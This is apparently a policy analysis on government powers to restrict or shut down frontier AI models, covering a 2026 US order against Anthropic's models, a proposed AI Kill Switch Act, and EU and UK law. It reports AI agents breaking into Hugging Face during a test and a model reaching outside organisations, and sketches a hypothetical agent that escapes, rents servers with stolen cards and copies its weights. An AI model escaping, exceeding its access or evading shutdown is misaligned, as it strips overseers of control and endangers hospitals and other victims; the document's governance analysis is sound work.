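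This worry is easier to understand given what Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

The statement needs heavy qualification. KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* cites an official who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The official confirmed that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly secure systems within hours, during tests that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies, but added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The Economist had also published the statement, and the article's author corrected people online who began to claim that Mythos had hacked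 the NSA. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*, the author explained that this was an authorised test in which Mythos worked with other tools.

The NSA declined to comment, so the public does not know how many systems the testers examined or how far they got. But even the cautious account would alarm the people responsible for those systems. If a model can find serious weaknesses in classified networks in an afternoon, having a few weeks to repair them matters a lot.

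US allies shared the worry. On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that leading AI models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and adds, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

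CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that the agencies did not specifically cite any secret evidence for this. They gave organisations familiar advice, which was to install security updates faster, replace systems that no longer get them, limit who has access, and rehearse for a break-in. They did not ask anyone to restrict AI models. Their statement came too late to have caused the order, but it is good evidence that security officials in five countries, and not only Anthropic's critics in the White House, took the danger seriously.

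Officials were worried about China as well. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but did not report what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

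A better-documented dispute was over Project Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's warning gave part of the government a reason to do what it already wanted.

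Some people in the industry saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute. Judge Lin's August ruling against the Pentagon makes retaliation more plausible, though the ruling was not about Lutnick's letter.

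Other facts count against punishment as the main motive. Bessent, who received Jassy's warning, had earlier helped repair relations between Anthropic and the White House. On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, although its chief executive had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit nine days earlier. Someone who wanted to hurt Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, could have kept Fable 5 off the market for much longer.

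The most likely explanation is that security officials were already frightened of what Mythos-class models could do and who was getting them when Amazon's report arrived. The earlier quarrel probably made them less willing to believe Anthropic when it called the bypass minor.

### Whether the order was a show of strength

The case is strong evidence that the US government will restrict a developer before any large disruption has happened. The government did not need an attack, a new law or public anger to act. It paid no compensation, and the order mainly took up officials' time.

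The order did more harm to others than to the government. Anthropic had recently reached a valuation of $965 billion, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that investors now had to consider the risk that Washington could switch off its models at will. Security teams lost a tool they used to find flaws. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that when others control your infrastructure, they can unplug it. A government that suffers so little from an order may be too ready to issue another.

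Anthropic complied in under five hours, but its quick compliance is less informative than it seems about how AI companies would respond to a broader order. The company faced criminal penalties, wanted good relations with Washington before its share sale, and publicly called the order a misunderstanding that it hoped to clear up soon. It could also keep selling its other models and training new ones. A company told to stop all training indefinitely would have much more reason to fight in court or move work abroad.

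The government was improvising, so the quick reversal does not prove that the order was a bluff. An executive order of 2 June had adopted a voluntary scheme for testing new models, and ten days later the government was devising a compulsory one for a single company. It published no criteria for lifting the controls. Allies, security experts and members of both parties objected, and the government never obtained safeguards that nobody could bypass.

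Lutnick's one letter got Anthropic to change its safeguards and promise early access to future models. He loosened the controls in a letter on 26 June but reserved the right to tighten them again and to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, with no public sign that it had received a similar letter. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, argues that the United States now has a licensing system for leading models but does not want to admit it. OpenAI's behaviour supports this argument, since a company has little practical freedom to refuse a request if it expects refusal to lead to a shutdown.

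The order was legally improvised but effective. It supports the prediction that a home government would quickly cut off access to a model after a serious cyberattack, at least for a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence on whether the government would stop companies from building more powerful models. Federal agencies and approved companies got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5 back, which resembles closer control more than a crackdown. The episode was only a mild test, since no hospitals had closed and few voters were angry.

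An export letter would also be the wrong tool for some kinds of disruption, because it works by cutting off a company's users. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI's own tests, and a rule about foreign users would not have stopped American staff from running them. The US government seems not to have issued a similar order after that break-in, even though it was an actual intrusion and the June bypass had only been a possible route to one.

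Commerce does not seem to have issued a second order of this kind against any other model by early December 2026, but it does not publish is-informed letters, so one could have gone unnoticed. Its next known step on remote access came in November, when BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule to stop companies getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Unlike the June order, this was a published general rule, and it targeted particular countries instead of all foreigners.

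## The legal powers governments hold or seek over AI companies

Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic obeyed it within hours, and no court decided whether it was legal. After a real attack, officials would need to know what they could order that same day. American officials would have to use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. The European Commission can force a model off the market, but its procedure is designed for months-long investigations. Britain is still working out which powers it needs.

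### What American officials can order today

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement for AI developers. The director of the NSA uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can let officials help choose those partners.

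The June order also specifies that this scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. The order did not forbid Lutnick's letter ten days later, which relied on export law, but an official could not cite it as authority to shut down a model.

Its binding instructions are for the government's own departments. CISA must issue directives on defending civilian federal systems, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures could reduce the damage from an attack, but they would not stop the model carrying it out.

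The Defense Production Act is more forceful. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. The first puts the government's orders ahead of a supplier's other orders, and agencies use it regularly, including for software. The second lets the president make a company accept a contract, or allocate its "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the president chooses. Presidents have seldom used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits.

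After a serious attack, US officials could use the Defense Production Act to demand priority access to a company's best model to find the flaw the attackers were using, or to a cloud company's computers to restore a hospital's records. Another part of the act lets the government collect information, and President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests.

The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to stopping a model, because Congress wrote it to make companies supply things. Its wording is broad enough for a government lawyer to argue that the president may allocate all of a company's computing power to defence work, leaving none for the dangerous model, but nobody has tried this. The maximum penalty for wilful disobedience is also only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, although few executives would want to risk prison.

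The act was nearly tested in February, when Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. Within days the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to the supply-chain designation, Lawfare reported. Rozenshtein thought the government had a reasonable case for demanding the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be much harder to defend, because it would amount to demanding a new product and might also violate the company's freedom of speech. The same doubt would arise if, after an attack, officials ordered a developer to retrain a model to make it safer.

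The Defense Production Act may not be in force. Most of its powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), written for a stopgap spending law, extended them to 11 December. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in early September. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend the act by five years but add conditions on when a president may use its main section.

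Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a US president who declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad can freeze foreigners' property and forbid Americans to deal with them. An emergency over foreign hacking has been in effect since 2015, so the Treasury could sanction a hacking gang on the day of an attack, and every American cloud company would then have to stop renting it computers.

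This law is poorly suited to an American company's escaped agents, because the threat would come from inside the United States. It also does not let a president block the exchange of "informational materials". In 2020 that exception helped persuade two federal judges to stop Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and a developer could argue that it also covers a model's answers. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of the tariffs Trump had imposed under the same law. Rozenshtein takes that decision as a sign that judges distrust claims of vast power based on ambiguous wording, which would also count against reading the Defense Production Act broadly.

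### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would give the government a power designed for this purpose. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or something similar, if they and their affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exclude the newest models, since a model released in June earned nothing the year before. The Department of Homeland Security could correct this when it updates the definitions, which the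 bill requires it to do every year.

The department could issue an emergency order once one of four things had happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- the AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something its developer or operator did not intend, which killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
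- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the harm trigger requires a victim, so the government could act before anyone died. The last two triggers are very broad. An agent that took a forbidden shortcut while repairing a customer's website and left the shortcut out of its log might meet both.

The secretary of homeland security would make the decision through CISA's director, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate. It could suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop the model from running or shut it down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have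 to consider whether each step could itself disrupt critical infrastructure, which is a danger if hospitals depend on the model.

The company would have to keep the model's weights and records, warn its users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

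Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would ruin it. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the same fine would be less than a sixth of revenue. An executive there who was sure the government had made a mistake might choose to pay rather than obey the order, at least for a week or two.

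The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the trouble over Anthropic's models in June, but the bill may cover neither. It excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July attack began inside a structured test. The bill also applies to systems that a company offers to others, whereas Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that one of the models was unreleased. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that agents attacking a real company have left any such environment. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing".

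The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards fits even less well. Amazon's researchers got the model to do what they asked, and it neither resisted a shutdown nor caused any known harm. The bill's phrase "unintended by a developer or operator" also leaves criminal use uncertain. If a gang used a commercial model to close hospitals, the gang would have intended the closures but the developer would not, and it is unclear whether the developer's lack of intent would be enough.

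In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which the sponsors would have to introduce it again. It could have better prospects then, because Democrats will control the House and elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November. The rival FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors. As introduced, it would also stop states from adding some duties of their own, and Lieu rejects federal rules that prevent states from setting stricter ones. An outline Trahan published in November would keep stricter state laws, which could make a compromise easier.

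### California's suit against OpenAI

States can act without Congress. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

A judge can issue a temporary order within days, or even hours, if a state shows that harm is imminent. California sued four months after the break-in, long after the agents were off, so its suit could not have helped Hugging Face the week of the break-in. The suit could still force OpenAI to hand over documents and its staff to answer questions under oath, and a court could eventually order the company to change how it runs its tests. The White House cannot drop a state's case, which gives California some leverage over a company that federal officials want to protect.

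Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days in every case.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act has set rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information and test models. The Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU or make the company withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These rules apply to any company that supplies a model in the EU, so the Commission has more direct authority over American developers than most foreign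 governments do.

It has used that authority slowly so far. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The questions were about the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations.

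On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against both companies. The decision could come in December or slip to January, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). Two days later the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). So it would have taken at least five months from the July break-in to open a case, and longer to decide one. The enforcement powers were only weeks old when the AI Office began, so later cases may move faster.

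Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act applies at all, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The companies' best argument is that the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test, and one of the models was unreleased.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which could describe the attack on Hugging Face's servers. But the act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. The Commission has a stronger argument under the act's duties for developers of the most powerful models, who must assess and reduce serious risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The exemption is also harder to invoke for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had supplied the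 model in the EU by the time of the attack. OpenAI had begun giving it to selected partners in June.

The exemption therefore looks like a plausible defence for the unreleased model but a weak one for the companies' general security practices. If the companies win on this point, the act would not cover some of their most dangerous work, such as hacking tests run without safeguards.

### Britain's plans

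The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, announces very little that a minister could use against an AI company. The government will extend two pilot projects in which AI helped to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in its systems. It will consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities against AI that escapes human control, and look at how companies could report near misses. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. These incidents could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

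Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release systems they cannot adequately control, though for now this is only a request.

Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations with the force of law when an event threatens serious damage, including through the loss of communications or health services. They could use these to make a British data centre switch off particular machines. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days of receiving them, and they last no more than 30 days. No government has used this power, even during Covid, so its first use would be in a crisis.

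On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It could make governments quicker to warn one another, but it will not give anyone a shutdown power in the near future. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill.

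| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Reach over foreign companies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | A developer volunteers | NSA director designates models | Access up to 30 days before partners | Only those that take part | Early access and testing |
| Defense Production Act | A national defence need | President | Days | Weak outside the US | Priority supply, information |
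| US emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | President and Treasury | Hours | Strong if they depend on American firms or dollars | Frozen assets, banned dealings |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | One of four kinds of incident | Homeland security secretary | Hours, once officials know | Any that meet the revenue test, if the US can enforce it | Slowdown, suspension, shutdown, fines |
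| California's suit | An alleged breach of the law | A judge | Months or years, or days for a temporary order | Those doing business in California | Court orders, penalties |
| EU AI Act | A breach of the rules or a serious risk | European Commission | Months | Any that supply models in the EU | Restriction, withdrawal, fines |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | An emergency threatening serious damage | Ministers, then Parliament | Hours | Their operations in Britain | Temporary regulations |

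### An agent that escapes at 2 a.m.

Suppose an American developer is testing an agent, and at 2 a.m. Washington time the agent gets onto the internet. It uses stolen card details to rent computers from an American cloud company's data center in the Netherlands and from smaller firms in Germany and Brazil. By 3 a.m. it is using those computers to break into hospital networks.

The reach of a shutdown order depends on where the model is running. In the simplest case, the model is still in the developer's data centre, and the rented computers only carry out its instructions. The developer can then stop the agent within minutes by switching off the test, without an order. An order would help only if the staff hesitated, as OpenAI's did in June when a monitoring tool flagged their evaluation. Any ransomware the agent had already installed in the hospitals would keep working after the shutdown.

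The harder case is an agent that has copied its own model to the rented computers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it would take about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and a little over two hours at a tenth of that speed. Anthropic took almost five hours to switch off its models after Lutnick's letter arrived, so an order carried out at that pace would come too late to prevent the copy. Developers can guard against this by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold a model. A stolen copy would need expensive AI chips to run, which narrows the search to data centres that rent them out.

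An agent could avoid the copying by downloading an open-weight model onto the rented machines and giving it the job. An order to the developer would then have no further effect.

In both of the harder cases, officials have to deal with the companies that own the computers, and the quickest way is to phone them. A cloud company's terms of service allow it to suspend an account opened with a stolen card without waiting for a judge. If the German firm refused or did not answer, the Americans would need help from German police or a German court. The United States, the Netherlands, Germany and Brazil all belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires each member to have a contact on duty day and night. Those contacts mainly help preserve evidence and find suspects, so somebody would still need authority under local law to switch the machines off.

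American warrants would help the government act on computers inside the United States, but would not extend to a server in Brazil. In 2021, a court allowed the FBI to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned American servers.

The Kill Switch Act would add less than its name suggests. Homeland Security might not learn of the escape that night, since the developer would have 15 days to report it, and the company's lawyers could argue that the structured-testing exclusion applied. An order could bind the developer but not the German and Brazilian firms. The Act might help most by making the developer keep its records, because they would show which computers the agent had rented. A developer that wiped its test machines in a panic could destroy the best evidence of where the agent had gone.

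The European Commission could do almost nothing before morning, because taking a model off the European market would not affect an unreleased model or the machines that model had rented. Governments could prepare for such an emergency by agreeing with the large cloud companies on whom to call and what evidence is enough to suspend an account.

### Whether to settle the procedure before an emergency

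Some lawyers who favour regulation worry about where these laws would put the power. Kristoffersen and Mailyn Fidler argue in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (2026) that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. The bills before Congress differ on these choices. Lieu and Moran would give the shutdown power to Homeland Security, while the FRONTIER Act's supporters do not want AI governance "buried inside the national security apparatus". A bill from Senator John Kennedy, which the Senate blocked in September, would have left that power with private companies.

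The worry is reasonable because a model labelled a cyber threat may also be helping hospitals to repair their systems, so officials deciding whether to shut it down have to choose whose security comes first. The government never published the evidence that persuaded it to act against Anthropic in June. The Kill Switch Act would not necessarily lead to more disclosure. It requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline and does not require publication, and it exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws.

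Supporters of the bill reply that the government will act in an emergency whether or not Congress has written a procedure. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for facing the problem "before a crisis forces the question". Lawfare also argues for preparing early, warning that another sudden jump in capability could leave officials with a choice between a crackdown and accepting the model. Lutnick's letter supports their argument, because officials lacked a suitable law and used one that didn't fit.

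The reply is right about timing. An official acting under the Kill Switch Act would have to identify one of four triggers, keep the order proportionate and expect a judge to review it. Lutnick's letter required less. But a trigger as loose as "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" would let an official skip most of the reasoning that Kristoffersen and Fidler want to protect. Congress could tighten the triggers and require written reasons within a few days. It could also add an expiry date, because a shutdown order under the bill would last until the secretary or a court lifted it. A British emergency regulation ends after 30 days at most.

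## Whether restricting the leading developers reduces the danger

A government with clear legal power to shut down an AI model would still have to decide whether doing so would make anyone safer. Attackers may be able to switch to a different model, and some of the people who lose access will have been using the model to protect hospitals and banks.

### Weighing the harm prevented against the cost

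Let L be the harm that a government expects from misuse of a particular AI model. Restricting the model prevents only a share of that harm, s, because some attackers will switch to another model. Defenders also lose access to the model, and with it protection worth D. Let C be the commercial and strategic losses, such as lost sales and lost influence abroad. The restriction is worthwhile when sL is greater than D + C.

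As an invented example, suppose L is 100, D is 30 and C is 20. If attackers struggle to find a substitute and s is 0.8, the restriction prevents 80 units of harm. Subtracting the 50 units for D and C leaves a net gain of 30. If most attackers can switch and s is 0.2, the restriction prevents only 20 units, for a net loss of 30. It breaks even when s is 0.5. Two people can therefore agree that a model is very dangerous and still disagree about restricting it, because one of them expects attackers to find something almost as good.

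### How easily attackers can switch

Open-weight models are the most obvious substitute for the leading developers' models, because no company can cut off an attacker who has downloaded one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier American models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best models from four months earlier. In attacks on simulated networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind. A full attempt on a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the American model it matched.

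Some people made much stronger claims for GLM-5.2. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, wrote that it had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding", and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cited tests by two security firms, Semgrep and Graphistry, that put it level with leading American models. Such results depend heavily on the software around the model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of Graphistry's 59 problems, while Claude Opus solved 35 when it ran inside Graphistry's own tool.

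Finding a flaw is also easier than turning it into a working attack. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), US government testers gave models known flaws in the engine that runs web pages in Chrome and measured how well they could turn them into attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 made credible progress on open-ended research into flaws but never finished a task. So the claim that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos was at best true of finding flaws.

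The Chrome scores give a crude estimate of s. If harm were proportional to the score, an attacker limited to GLM-5.2 would do about 63 per cent less damage than one using Mythos Preview, and in the example above restriction would do more good than harm. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was selling to the public, scored 40.7 with its outer safeguards switched off. An attacker who bypassed those safeguards would do only 29 per cent less damage than with Mythos Preview, and restriction would then do more harm than good. Restricting one company while its competitors keep selling similar models is therefore much less effective than restricting all of them.

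Harm is not really proportional to a test score, because a partly completed attack on a well-defended browser achieves very little. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of 41 attempts, whereas the best American models averaged 20. That July result suggests that attackers had no good open substitute for those models against the hardest targets. But withholding the newest model would not stop attackers who can breach easier targets with older ones. Early in 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, one attacker reportedly used AI to compromise hundreds of servers at nine Mexican government organisations and steal hundreds of millions of citizens' records, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

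Open-weight models then improved quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released its weights about two weeks later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI, an independent group, also found GLM-5.3 dangerous.

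The Epoch researchers studied the "patch gap", the time between programmers publishing the code of a fix and users receiving the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 used published fixes to attack all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours, but the researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on experiments and setup. They spent a similar sum on Chrome without success.

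Anthropic expected a head start of 6 to 12 months when it announced Mythos Preview in April, and its researchers say it got about five. But the leading companies improved too, and by December OpenAI's newest models could take over a test network that no earlier model had taken over. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap at six to seven months in October. So s is high when a leading model is new and much lower half a year later. If a government restricts a model indefinitely, most of the benefit comes in the first few months, while the drawbacks last as long as the restriction does.

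For some attackers, s may be close to zero from the start. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that criminals could transform their whole business with a capable model they run privately. Anthropic ended the 2025 espionage campaign because it could see what the hackers were doing on its servers, so a careful gang might prefer a weaker model that nobody is monitoring. Access restrictions can also fail. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* mentions that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

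However, restricting the leading developers could slow the spread of substitutes if their competitors rely on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A company that keeps its model's hacking abilities off the market would also keep them out of those competitors' training data. American officials and researchers suspect Chinese companies of distillation. A White House adviser accused Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation. The evidence is still circumstantial, and the gap between the leading developers and their competitors narrowed in 2026 while American companies were restricting more.

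### What defenders lose

Hugging Face's experience in July is the clearest case of filters hindering defenders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the filters on two commercial models, Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the company's investigation. The company instead used GLM-5.2 to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents, which let the security team work out in hours what would usually take days. Because GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the stolen passwords in the log never left the company.

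An essay in Foreign Policy In Focus blamed Washington for this, arguing that "the attack came from an American lab and the usable defense came from China". The blame is partly misplaced, since a company's filters blocked the work and no government order was in force at the time. But Anthropic had just added a stricter filter to Fable 5 to get the June order lifted, and that filter also blocked more requests that were harmless. Government pressure can therefore raise D even after a restriction ends. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards. It advised defenders to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

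Hugging Face lost little because it had a substitute. The open-weight models that attackers switch to are also available to defenders, so D falls along with s. If D is 30 when s is 0.8 but only 7.5 when s is 0.2, then restricting the model at s = 0.2 loses 7.5 instead of 30, which is still a mistake but a much smaller one. Defenders who cannot switch lose more. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and a small hospital is unlikely to have the computers to run it or anyone who knows how.

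### Whether a delay gives defenders enough time

The best argument for restriction is that it lets defenders use the model first. By the time attackers have a comparable model, software makers will have repaired many of the flaws it would have found. The simple calculation omits this benefit because it assumes that restriction does nothing to reduce the harm attackers can still cause by switching to another model.

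To include it, suppose that the 100 units of harm are spread evenly over two years and that a comparable open-weight model appears after six months. The restriction itself prevents a quarter of the harm, so s is 0.25. If defenders use the six months to prevent a share r of the remaining 75, the total benefit is 25 + 75r. For the benefit to exceed costs of 50, r must be more than a third. A ban that also shuts out defenders has almost no chance of reaching that share, because nobody is using the model to find flaws.

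The evidence on r is discouraging so far. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived, but users are protected only after someone writes a fix and they install it. IAPS warns that faster discovery is already straining the programmers who write fixes and will leave the organisations that install them with growing backlogs.

Organisations are slow to install fixes, especially where an attack would do the most damage. In a 2024 survey cited by IAPS, only 15 per cent of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment installed security updates at least monthly. About half said they lacked staff or expertise, and about half worried about having to stop their machines. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack using it fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and to 20 hours by April 2026. A fix can reveal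 the flaw to attackers, so a water company that takes three months to install it can be worse off in the meantime.

Attackers have exploited only 5 to 6 per cent of known flaws in the past, according to Just Security. If AI doubles the number of known flaws and that share stays the same, attackers will exploit twice as many. The share could also rise, because models can now write a working attack on their own, which used to take experts a lot of time.

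### The case for leaving developers free

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, argues that the danger was exaggerated. In the autumn he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little seemed to have changed more than a month after anyone could download it. He adds that an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious web page.

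In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) returned to this claim after a run of serious flaws that people called "Black October". He mostly stood by it but said he was nervous, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make. He thinks the chaos has so far been mostly confined to companies that run large digital services.

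GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened in April, though, because large software companies had been repairing their systems with Mythos Preview for almost five months by the time Z.ai released the model's weights. The calm in September could mean that such models were never very dangerous, or that the delay worked. A month or two is also a short time for criminals to change their methods. Lambert's observation is good evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but it does little to show that delaying Mythos Preview was a mistake.

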